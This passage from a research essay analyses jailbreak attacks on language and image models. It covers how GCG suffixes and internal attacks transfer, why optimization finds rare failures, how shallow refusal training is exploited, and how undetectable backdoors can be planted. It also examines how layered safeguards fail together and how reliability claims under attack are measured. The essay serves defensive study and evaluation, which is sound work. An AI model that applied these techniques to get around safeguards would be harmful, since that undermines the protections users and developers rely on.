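To test the idea, Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Each labelled about 95% of small photographs correctly. The researchers then searched for a single pattern that would make one classifier mislabel 20 images of one class as another. They added the pattern either to the pixels or to the activations at one of four internal layers. Pixel patterns worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the one they were found on, or slightly less well. Internal patterns did much worse on the other classifiers, although those added at the first of the four layers sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because the networks' activations had not yet diverged much.

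This is the paper's cleanest comparison because it applied both kinds of attack to the same networks. One weakness is that the pixel changes could be large. If brightness ran from 0 to 1, as is common, even the smallest limit of 0.25 allowed plainly visible changes, and a visible pattern may transfer because it looks like the other class.

For language models, Gupta and colleagues used learned internal prefixes, often called soft prompts. Each prefix consisted of 80 vectors that did not have to match any token, placed before the request's own token vectors. The researchers optimized prefixes on eight models and tried each prefix on the other models with the same vector length. Almost none of the prefixes made the other models more harmful.

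This result is weaker evidence. The search was unstable, and even on the source model its success depended heavily on the random seed. Gupta and colleagues also did not test text suffixes on the same eight models, but compared the prefixes with the 2023 results on GPT-3.5 and other chatbots. Text suffixes often fail to transfer between model families too, so both kinds of attack might have failed to transfer between some of these pairs.

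In a follow-up test that strengthens the result, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved 13 versions during training. Prefixes consistently transferred between these versions, often with no loss of success. The average cosine similarity between two versions' vectors for the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

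However, some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99 on a measure that ignores rotations. Two models with similar representations in different coordinates would be expected to score high on that measure and close to zero on cosine similarity. A large component common to all texts could also produce a high score, because the printed formula does not subtract the average vector first. Gupta and colleagues suggest that internal attacks might start to transfer if larger models converge on similar representations. By their own derivation, though, it would not be enough for the representations to match only after a rotation.

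The third experiment used text suffixes on 16 vision-language models from the collection Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used in their image experiments. Gupta and colleagues ran GCG on two models at a time and tested the suffix on the other 14, without giving any of them an image. A single suffix could succeed on anywhere from 0 to 100% of requests, depending on the target model. Transfer tended to be stronger when the source and target shared a language model, but sharing an image encoder made little difference. Some successful suffixes also drew harmful replies that did not resemble the opening they were optimized to produce, which suggests that they weakened refusal more generally.

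Without an image, a vision-language model is essentially a language model with some extra training, so the experiment mostly repeats earlier tests of text transfer. Some of its target models were also closely related to the source model. Still, it shows that text attacks can transfer within a set of models where image attacks did not.

Another test points more directly to the projector. When Gupta and colleagues optimized vectors at the projector's output, using only the language model behind it, the attacks did transfer. Similarly, Schaeffer and colleagues had found that their images did not transfer between two models that started from identical weights if one of them began training with a stage that updated only the projector.

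### A rival explanation for the images

Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that images might fail to transfer because the search has so many possible images that it can easily find one that exploits quirks of the source model. A 20-token suffix has roughly 10^100 possible values, while their images had about 10^2,000,000. This would also explain why breaking eight models at once took no longer than breaking one.

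The result with internal prefixes fits both explanations, because a prefix is made of internal vectors and also gives the search far more freedom than a suffix does. On a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, a prefix of 80 vectors contains 327,680 adjustable numbers. The results on classifiers are better evidence for Gupta and colleagues' account, because pixel patterns transferred even though the search could adjust thousands of numbers.

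More recent evidence also weakens the premise that attacks on internal vectors do not transfer. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports images that work on many requests and transfer to models from other families, even when the images are optimized on only one model. A different projector therefore makes transfer harder but does not rule it out.

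### Features that separately trained models share

The derivation does not explain why independently built models respond alike to a meaningless string. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for image classifiers. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker changes every image in the most damaging way allowed, within a small limit. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats than of dogs might be useful but not robust. Because training rewards accuracy, different networks can learn to rely on the same texture, and an attack that alters it can then fool all of them.

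To test this, they altered training images slightly so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each image with the network's wrong answer, so an image that looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. When all images of a class received the same wrong label, accuracy was still 43.7%, although a network that relied on the visible content would have been wrong nearly every time. The tiny changes must have contained information that is useful for classifying real images.

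The account also predicts which networks an attack should transfer to. Among five network designs, the original attacks more often fooled those that learned more from the altered images.

Shared features do not explain every failure, and Ilyas and colleagues did not claim they do. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the two tests and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They then used changes chosen to fool one network but not other copies trained from different random seeds. Networks trained on those images scored 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing, so the changes that did not transfer had taught them almost nothing about real images.

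Such private failures become rarer as the allowed change grows. When each pixel could change by at most 3/255 of its range, about 40% of successful attacks hardly affected the other copies' outputs. At a limit of 8/255, the figure was 0.2%. Larger changes leave more room to alter features the copies share, and gradient searches seem to alter mostly those features when the limit allows it. Neither study tested language models, and nothing in a 20-token suffix corresponds to a small change in a pixel's brightness.

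### Similar data and imitation

Models may share features because their training data overlaps. Zou and colleagues suggested that some transfer may be normal between language models trained on similar sources. Most developers use large amounts of web text, so this overlap could explain why attacks transfer between different companies' models. The explanation is hard to test because few capable models lack that overlap.

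Similar training data is clearly not enough for attacks to transfer. Crawford and colleagues' copies were trained on identical data, yet still had failures that the other copies did not share, and suffixes did not transfer between two sizes of Llama 2 in the 2024 tests. Two models may not even need to see the same examples. In Ilyas and colleagues' account, samples from the same distribution are enough, because the samples contain the same useful patterns.

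Imitation is a more specific explanation, and Zou and colleagues suspected that it explained transfer from Vicuna to ChatGPT. They proposed making similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether transfer to those models would improve. In a partial test in the same paper, suffixes optimized on models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success on a group of other models, but an average over several targets cannot show whether imitating Claude helped against Claude in particular.

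The best evidence comes from *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), a version of the study of 20 open models mentioned earlier. In three pairs of models, training one on the other's harmless replies made their representations more similar. Attacks made for the trained model then worked better on the other model than attacks made for it before the training. This supports imitation as a cause of transfer, but it doesn't show how much of Vicuna's success against GPT-3.5 came from imitation.

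### Agreement on ordinary text

Gupta and colleagues' proof requires two networks to agree on every input, but training and ordinary tests compare models only on inputs people are likely to send. Suppose every training example consists of two equal numbers, x₁ = x₂. The functions 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂ then agree on all the training data, and would agree on any more data of the same kind. But on the input (1, 5), they return 2, 6 and 10.

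Meaningless suffixes are unfamiliar inputs of this kind. The fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 described earlier matched the original on plain requests but not on these suffixes. *Snare* (2026) reports almost no transfer in either direction between models and the same models with a small trained add-on. However, the add-on was a defence against suffix searches, so it was meant to change how the model responds to them.

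Two models are more likely to also agree on strange inputs if they share features, were trained on similar data, or if one imitates the other, but none of these guarantees it. We therefore can't tell from matching scores on ordinary requests whether a suffix that breaks one model will break the other.

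## Why optimization finds failures that sampling misses

Finding a failure that occurs on one natural input in a billion takes about a billion random samples. Yet GCG often finds a working suffix after testing 256,000 candidates. Possible explanations address either why such failures exist or why a search can find them.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

A lock with nine dials, each with ten positions, has a billion possible codes. If only one code opens it, someone who tries codes blindly needs about half a billion tries on average. If the lock also clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct position, 90 tries are always enough, because the person can set each dial separately. The chance that a random code opens the lock is the same in both cases.

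Multilevel splitting is the statistical version of the clicks. Give every input x a score s(x), and suppose that the model fails when the score reaches a level L_K. Choose some lower levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, and let A_k be the event that s(x) ≥ L_k. An input that reaches one level has also reached all the levels below it, so

Pr(A_k | A_(k−1)) = Pr(A_k) / Pr(A_(k−1))

If we multiply these ratios together, along with Pr(A₁), the intermediate probabilities cancel:

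Pr(A_K) = Pr(A₁) × Pr(A₂ | A₁) × … × Pr(A_K | A_(K−1))

An event of probability 10⁻⁹ can be split into nine steps, each with probability 0.1. A program draws 1,000 inputs, keeps the 100 closest to failure, and refills the population with varied copies of them, as GA-AMLS does with activations. After nine rounds it has about 100 failures and has evaluated 9,000 inputs, counting 1,000 per round.

That count assumes the program can easily draw fresh, independent inputs above each level. Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2015) analyse this ideal case in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*. Splitting works best with many steps of equal probability. With n candidates, the variance of the estimate is about −p² log p / n, compared with p(1 − p)/n for blind sampling. To estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a standard error of 10%, splitting needs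 about 2,100 candidates at a time and 45,000 draws in all, while blind sampling needs 10¹¹ draws.

In practice, the program has to change each copy many times before the copy differs enough from its original. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) used 10,000 candidates and made 1,000 random changes to each at every level. That is 10 million evaluations per level, or roughly 90 million for an event of probability 10⁻⁹. Blind sampling needs only about 11 times as many to find its first failure, but splitting also estimates the probability and produces thousands of varied failures.

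Webb and colleagues' main test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had listed 500 properties that the network should satisfy, and exact methods had shown that it violated 172 of them on at least one input. Splitting found a violation of each of the 172. Blind sampling missed the eight rarest even after trying 10 billion inputs, which suggests that their probabilities were below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A typical run took three seconds with splitting and three minutes with blind sampling.

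Splitting only works if the score improves before the failure occurs. Webb and colleagues used the margin by which the wrong answer beats the right one, which changes gradually as the input changes. GCG uses its loss as the score. A suffix that raises the probability of an affirmative opening from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ lowers the loss by 4.6, even though the user still gets a refusal. Inputs with better scores must also be more likely to have failures among their variations. Otherwise the search improves the score without getting closer to a failure.

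Unlike a splitting method, GCG keeps only one string, so it cannot estimate how rare a failure is, but it also spends no computation on keeping its candidates representative. Choosing the best of 512 candidates amounts to nine yes-or-no choices, since 2⁹ = 512. Picking one of Llama 2's 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token strings takes about 300 such choices, which could in principle be made in 34 rounds. GCG runs for up to 500 rounds, so the number of possible strings does not by itself prevent it from finding a failure, provided that reducing the loss moves the search toward one.

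### The distance to a flat boundary

In images, there is also a geometric reason why rare failures can be close at hand. Suppose that a classifier labels an image correctly and makes errors only beyond a flat boundary at distance d. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each of the image's n numbers. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part is a normal variable with standard deviation s, however large n is. If Z is a standard normal variable and Φ its cumulative distribution function, the error rate is

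μ = Pr(sZ > d) = Φ(−d/s), and so d = −s Φ⁻¹(μ)

The squared length of the whole noise vector is a sum of n squares that average s² each, so its typical length is s√n.

If the noise has standard deviation s in each dimension, an error rate of 10⁻⁹ puts the boundary about 6s away. In 10,000 dimensions, typical noise has a length of 100s, nearly 17 times that distance, yet it almost never crosses the boundary. Its length is spread over 10,000 directions, so it usually moves the image only about s along the direction that leads to the boundary. Someone who knows that direction, for example from the gradient, can put the whole change into it and cross the boundary with a change of just over 6s.

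Making failures rarer moves the boundary surprisingly little:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.3s |
| 10⁻³ | 3.1s |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.8s |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.0s |
| 10⁻¹² | 7.0s |

If a developer reduced the error rate from one in a million to one in a trillion, blind sampling would need a million times more samples to find a failure, but an attacker would need to change the input by only about 50% more.

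Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested whether real image classifiers fit this picture. For each test image, they measured how much noise it took for the classifier to get 1% of noisy copies wrong, then used a gradient search to look for the nearest error. Most of the results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. In one example, the classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a photograph as a miniature poodle at s = 0.08. The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. (It found an error with a different wrong label much closer, at 0.024.)

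For the same failure probability, a curved boundary cannot keep failures farther from typical noisy images than a flat one. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a region of any shape has probability μ under the noise, at least half of the noisy images lie within −s Φ⁻¹(μ) of it, and a flat boundary reaches this limit. The five classifiers that Ford and colleagues compared with the limit were already close to it, so their errors could be moved much farther from typical noisy images only by reducing their error rate in noise.

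The theorem applies to noisy images, and a clean image can be further from the nearest error than a noisy one. Ford and colleagues found one clear exception to the flat-boundary picture, a digit-reading network trained on adversarial examples. It resisted small changes better than an ordinary network but did no better on images with random noise.

### What changes with tokens

With tokens, the natural measure of distance between two texts is the number of positions at which they differ. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) cites a result of this kind for inputs whose n positions vary independently. Suppose the failure region has probability μ. According to *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, the share of inputs that are within b changed positions of a failure is at least

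1 − e^(−b²/n) / μ

For μ = 10⁻⁹, this share reaches one half when b is about 4.6√n. In an input of 10,000 tokens, that is 463 changes, or less than 5% of the text. In an input of 20 tokens, it is almost 21 changes, more than the number of positions, so the formula gives no guarantee for a short suffix. The formula also assumes independent tokens, but the words of a real sentence depend heavily on one another.

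A failure may exist near a given input and still be hard to find. When failures make up a constant share of inputs, *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives a method for finding a nearby one in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends this to smaller failure regions. The method needs only a way to draw inputs and a yes-or-no test for failure, but failures must still be common enough for random sampling to find them at a reasonable rate. These results therefore explain how to find a failure near a given input, but not how GCG finds failures that sampling would miss.

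The closest counterpart to the flat boundary may be inside the model, where activations vary continuously. Ball and colleagues found that how far a suffix pushed activations along the refusal direction predicted its success much better than how far it moved them at right angles to that direction. This resembles the image case, in which only movement towards the boundary matters. But an attacker who chooses tokens cannot produce every activation, so there may be no text that reaches a boundary that is close in activation space. Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to activations instead of text because it is difficult to apply directly to discrete text.

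### Many working suffixes

GCG does not have to find one particular string. In experiments by Zou and colleagues and by Ball and colleagues, different random seeds led to many different suffixes, though many of these were weak.

This variety is weak evidence of how common working suffixes are. Suppose that 100 searches find 100 different working suffixes, and that each search is equally likely to find any working suffix. We could then be 95% confident that at least 1,650 exist. If there were only 1,650 among 10⁹⁰ strings, blind sampling would almost certainly never find one. There may be vastly more, but counting search results is a poor way to estimate how many.

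Having many working suffixes helps random sampling as well as search. If they were a thousand times more common, random sampling would need a thousandth as many draws, on average, to find one. Their number therefore cannot by itself explain why search beats random sampling, but it does help explain why a search like GCG, which follows a single string and can get stuck, often succeeds without a lucky start.

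### A short target at the start of the reply

A search is also easier when it has to change only a few tokens of the reply. Write h₁ for the first token of a harmful answer and h₂… for the rest. The probability of the whole answer to a request x is

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂… | x, h₁)

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. Qi and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the first token has probability 0 and the rest of the answer would follow it with probability 1. In a less extreme case, training might reduce the first token's probability to 10⁻⁶ and leave the probability of the rest, given that token, unchanged. A suffix that restores the first token's probability then restores the probability of the whole answer. If training had also made each of the next 20 tokens ten times less likely, the suffix would have to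 overcome a further factor of 10²⁰.

To test how much this matters, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The model learned to refuse straight away half the time, and otherwise to switch to the refusal after between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained it on ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness, which fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5% on a comparison with a reference model.

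They then attacked both versions. HEx-PHI is the set of 330 harmful requests they had used before, and MaliciousInstruct is another such set. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG on AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| GCG on HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
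| Varied sampling settings on MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |
| Varied sampling settings on HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |

GCG's success rate fell by about 70% on AdvBench and by half on HEx-PHI, but it still worked better than supplying the opening directly. The first few tokens therefore don't fully explain why GCG works, which agrees with Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that a suffix does more than change the opening.

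For the last two rows of the table, Qi and colleagues changed only the settings for sampling the reply, such as the temperature, and did not search for a suffix. They varied these settings until a reply happened to open without a refusal. The weakness therefore makes failures easier to find by random sampling as well as by optimization.

Later work suggests that this weakness is avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of the training examples. Averaged over three models, its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the reply rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models became better at resisting supplied openings. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations can still reveal that a reply is harmful long after the model has begun writing it. The signal is clearest when the software inserts the marker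 that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of the reply.

### Inputs that training did not cover

Training lowers the average loss over a set of examples, so it corrects behaviour only on inputs like those in the set. If a kind of input occurs naturally with probability 10⁻⁹, a training set of a million natural inputs has only a 0.1% chance of containing even one. According to Wu and Hilton, this is why models that do well on average can still behave very badly on rare inputs.

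The same thing happens with replies. According to Qi and colleagues, people who write example answers rarely write one that starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses. Reinforcement learning trains the model on replies it generates itself. Once the model begins almost every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the later part of a harmful answer, so training can rarely penalize that part.

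A lack of training data can explain why a failure survives, but not why a search finds it. A model might behave well on inputs missing from its training data, and even if it behaves badly, the slope of its loss might not lead a search to the failure. Meta cannot have trained Llama 2 on GCG's suffixes, because Zou and colleagues attacked the model in the paper that introduced GCG. Yet GCG mostly failed on the 13-billion-parameter version.

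Adding the missing data doesn't always remove the failures either. Ford and colleagues trained an image classifier on noisy pictures until it labelled 99.9% of its training examples correctly, but it labelled only 77.5% of new pictures with the same noise correctly. The usual remedy for adversarial inputs is to search for them and train on the results, but Wu and Hilton note that this generally protects poorly against inputs found by other search methods.

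### A trigger that works like a password

All the searches described so far depend on partial progress. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how someone can build a failure that gives a search no partial progress to follow.

The construction starts with a simple checksum. The builder divides the input into blocks and adds a small circuit that checks a condition on each block and overrides the classifier when every block passes. Suppose there are 30 blocks and a random block passes half the time. A random input then passes all 30 checks with probability 2⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹. Someone who can read the circuit can fix the blocks one by one, but someone who sees only the classifier's answers learns nothing until all 30 blocks pass, and so needs about a billion tries.

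The stronger version uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The builder treats one part of each input as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the classifier. The builder can add a valid signature to any input with a small change, but anyone else would have to forge one.

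Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, without the secret key, no efficient program can find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even with access to all the weights. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Seeing many triggered inputs does not help an outsider make a new one. Anyone with the weights can see how to check a signature, but an almost correct signature fails just as a random one does, so a search can't use the check to measure whether it is getting closer.

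This is a deliberate construction for classifiers, and there is no evidence that ordinary training produces anything like it in a language model. An inspector who reads the weights might also notice the signature circuit, even if they couldn't trigger it. In a second construction, for a simpler kind of network, Goldwasser and colleagues hide the backdoor from anyone who inspects the weights. But the builder triggers this backdoor by adding the same secret vector to every input, so a single triggered input reveals that vector.

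A model's gradients can also become useless for optimization by accident. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for image classifiers that other researchers had already found ineffective. These defences had made the gradients vanish, so standard searches missed the remaining errors. Sampling random noise revealed the weakness, because the defended classifiers did no better on noisy images than they had without the defences.

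### How much natural probability says about cost

If a natural input triggers a failure with probability p, anyone who can sample natural inputs and recognize the failure will find one after about 1/p samples on average. This sets an upper limit on the expected computation needed to find a failure. For p = 10⁻⁹, inputs of 100 tokens and a model with 7 billion parameters, sampling takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, not counting the replies. This is roughly 4,000 times as much as a GCG search for one request, but still feasible. A trigger meant to be infeasible to find must therefore be far rarer than one in a billion.

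There is no corresponding lower limit. As the silent lock and the clicking lock illustrate, a failure's low natural probability does not by itself determine how much compute a search needs to find it.

Optimization also has mixed success on ordinary language models when rarity is defined by the model's own ranking of possible next tokens. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took passages from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten tokens to put in front of each one that would make a chosen token the most likely continuation. They used GCG for prompts of four or more tokens. On Falcon-7B, they succeeded for 89% of targets among the 75 tokens the model already ranked highest, but for only 46% of targets drawn evenly from the whole ranking.

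So unlikely outputs were harder to reach overall, but among the targets the search reached, the number of tokens needed was almost unrelated to the target's original rank. Four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely continuations the most likely. Bhargava and colleagues also prove that, in a single attention layer, no prompt up to a given length can produce certain outputs. Some of the 54% of targets that the search missed may be impossible to reach with ten tokens, while a better search may reach others.

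## What a reliability claim can say when someone chooses the input

A developer who runs a million ordinary prompts through a model and sees no failures can calculate a precise upper limit on how often the model fails in ordinary use, but not on how badly it behaves when someone chooses the input.

### A clean run of a million prompts

Suppose that each prompt is an independent draw from the natural distribution D, and that the model fails on such a draw with probability p. The probability that n prompts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a limit with 95% confidence, we need the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

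(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A million prompts without a failure therefore put an upper bound of about 3 in a million on the natural failure rate. A model with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

The calculation assumes that the judge detects every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6 in a million. The limit also falls slowly as the test grows, so showing that a model fails less than once in a trillion prompts would take three trillion prompts without a failure.

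This bound does not limit the failure probability on the worst input. If someone altered the model so that it always failed on one string with a natural probability of 10⁻³⁰, a test of a million natural prompts would almost certainly not include that string, so the result would be the same. The natural failure rate would rise by 10⁻³⁰, but the highest failure probability on any input would now be 1. The test also leaves uncertainty about the prompts it does include. If replies are random, one refusal is compatible with a failure probability of up to 95% on that prompt, by the same formula with n = 1. A tail forecast can estimate rates beyond those a test measures directly, but it also applies to only one distribution of queries.

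### A billion queries, a thousand of them with a suffix

Now let a small share ε of the traffic carry an adversarial suffix. If the natural failure rate is r and the suffix works with probability a, the expected number of failures in N queries is

N × [(1 − ε)r + εa]

A model with a natural failure rate of 10⁻¹² would be expected to fail 0.001 times in a billion ordinary queries. If one in a million of those queries instead carried a suffix that works 84% of the time, those thousand queries would add 840 expected failures. GCG's shared suffix reached that 84% rate on held-out requests to Llama 2 in 2023. The calculation assumes that every query with the suffix contains a harmful request of the kind it works on.

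Making the model a thousand times more reliable on ordinary prompts would barely change that total. Ordinary prompts and attacks contribute equally to it when only about one query in 840 billion carries the suffix, so the failure rate on ordinary prompts matters here only if attacks are almost absent.

All of this is consistent with the 3/n bound. The overall failure rate is 0.84 in a million, below the limit of 3 in a million, and a test on a million queries drawn from this traffic would find no failures 43% of the time. That limit allows up to 3,000 failures in a billion queries.

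### Two models guarding one decision

Developers often add a second model that checks the first one's replies, so that a harmful reply reaches the user only if both fail. If each fails on one harmful request in 10,000, the pair fails on one in 100 million only if their failures are independent.

Let a(x) and b(x) be the two models' failure probabilities on input x. Averaged over a distribution of requests, the probability that both fail is

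E[a(x)b(x)] = E[a(x)] × E[b(x)] + Cov(a(x), b(x))

The covariance is positive when the models tend to fail on the same inputs, and multiplying the averages leaves it out. An attacker who can pick x doesn't face the averages at all. Here are four cases, with invented rates apart from the 84%:

| Case | First model fails | Second fails when the first does | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, unrelated failures | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
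| Ordinary requests, same failures | 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Suffix that does not transfer | 0.84 | 10⁻⁴ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Suffix that transfers half the time | 0.84 | 0.5 | 0.42 |

A suffix that does not transfer removes most of the first model's protection, but the second model still stops nearly everything. If the suffix does transfer, the pair fails 42 million times as often as you would expect from multiplying the two models' failure rates. Measured transfer rates between models have ranged from zero to over 90%, so filling in the third column requires testing the particular pair.

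OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company trains the model to refuse biological misuse separately from its classifiers in order to "decorrelate" the safeguards. This should make it rarer for the same input to defeat both, though image classifiers trained from different random seeds still shared many failures. The useful figure is therefore how often the second safeguard fails on inputs that have already beaten the first. Testing the two together directly measures how often both fail, and OpenAI did part of its jailbreak testing that way.

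### Three standards of reliability

People who agree on all this arithmetic still disagree about what should count as reliable.

One standard for reliability is how a model behaves on the worst input anyone can find. The basic argument for this standard, from Wu and Hilton, is that inputs too rare to matter in training can become much more common once somebody selects them. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that testers should judge a defence by attacks tailored to it, and that these tests should at least include agent-written searches.

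People who favour the worst-case standard can account for an input filter by running the search again with the filter in place. Otherwise, the worst string they find may be one that never reaches the model, and it seems unfair to hold a failure against a system that would have blocked the input. GCG suffixes look so little like language that Jain and colleagues' simple filter caught every one aimed at Vicuna-7B. In the example above, a filter that stops 99% of the queries with the suffix cuts expected failures from 840 to 8.4. If the attackers switch to readable prompts that pass the filter and work 20% of the time, expected failures rise to 200, so the filter reduces failures by a factor of about four instead of a hundred. Readable attacks of this kind exist, since the most successful transferred prompts against GPT-4o started from text that a person had written.

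A second standard is the expected harm under realistic use and attack. The draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that Anthropic published in 2026 is close to this view, although it grades individual jailbreaks and does not calculate an expectation for a whole model. It scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
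- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the jailbreak adds nothing beyond what existing tools can do, the scoring stops at 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find the flaw before any other tool could, it would have been severe. The same output today would score 0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

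The main argument for counting harm is that much of it may need no suffix. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, notes that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. OpenAI also worries about users who combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into a harmful whole. In the billion-query example, suppose that one query in 10,000 is a plainly worded harmful request and the model answers 1% of these. That makes 1,000 failures, more than the 840 caused by the suffix. (The natural failure rate would then be about 10⁻⁶, not 10⁻¹².)

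Calculating the expected number of failures requires an attack rate, which nobody knows before release and which changes as attackers learn. If the suffix became public and its share of traffic rose to one query in 10,000, the expected number of failures would rise from 840 to 84,000 with no change in the model. A supporter can reply that the estimate should include this reaction, and Anthropic's scale partly does this by scoring how easily an attacker could obtain and use the technique. Reviewers may also raise a jailbreak's calculated level but not lower it. Calculating the harm for several attack rates would be more honest than picking one, but it would not settle which rate to plan for.

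The third standard is how much time, effort or money it takes to find a failure. OpenAI thinks any model based on deep learning probably has some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranks models by what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak them reliably. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong defences on the most capable models can give defenders time to use the new capabilities and prepare for their misuse, even if equally capable models without such defences appear later.

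Discovery costs are a weaker barrier when attackers share the results. A search that costs $100,000 comes to $10 each if 10,000 people use what it finds. A shared jailbreak may not last on a hosted model, because the company can fix it once it is known and suspend accounts that keep trying. Developers of open models, however, cannot patch copies that other people already hold. Attackers can also choose whichever sufficiently capable model is cheapest to jailbreak, which is the point of the leaderboard's subtitle, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". The leaderboard proposes a shared minimum standard built from defences that some developers already use in production, but this would raise the cost of jailbreaking the weakest models only if their developers adopted it.

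These standards use the same information in different ways. Let V(b) be the highest attack success rate that a search finds with budget b. The worst-case standard looks at V for the largest budget that seems relevant. The cost standard looks for the smallest b at which V(b) passes some threshold. Expected harm from attacks is a sum over attackers,

Σᵢ nᵢ × V(bᵢ) × hᵢ

where attacker i has budget bᵢ, makes nᵢ harmful requests and does harm hᵢ with each answer. Harm from ordinary use has to be added separately. A developer who publishes the whole curve lets readers apply whichever standard they prefer, with the reservation that any measured V(b) is a lower bound, because a better search might do more with the same budget.

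In one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used automated attackers that converse with the model and adapt their approach to its answers. It plots the "worst-case defender success rate as a function of attacker budget". With a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

### What a claim has to name

A usable reliability claim specifies the behaviour, the distribution of inputs, the attacker's access, the search budget, the number of tries and the judge used to score outputs. Changing any one of these can affect the result more than switching to a new generation of models.

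Reliability depends on which behaviour the attacker wants, because developers defend some areas much better than others. Davies reported that jailbreaking a model took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show why a reliability claim should specify the distribution of inputs. The model refused only 5.8% of one fixed set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology, while GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI explains that attacker models wrote these prompts to get past GPT models, and that the older models' scores do not represent real traffic. The comparison probably also overstates the newer model's advantage, since prompts designed to beat earlier models may work less well on a later one. However, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which is some evidence that the model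 did not improve only by learning particular attacks. A claim can also cover a single technique. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers variants of one attack and does not limit how often other attacks could succeed.

Access includes what the tester can see and which safeguards are switched on. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it prototypes, the reasoning of the safety monitors, and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. OpenAI also switched off selected protections. Ordinary users have none of this access, so a jailbreak that such a team finds in a day might take an outsider much longer. A model's name is also not enough to identify the system that was tested. Anthropic's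 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards, so a jailbreak rate for one form does not apply to the other.

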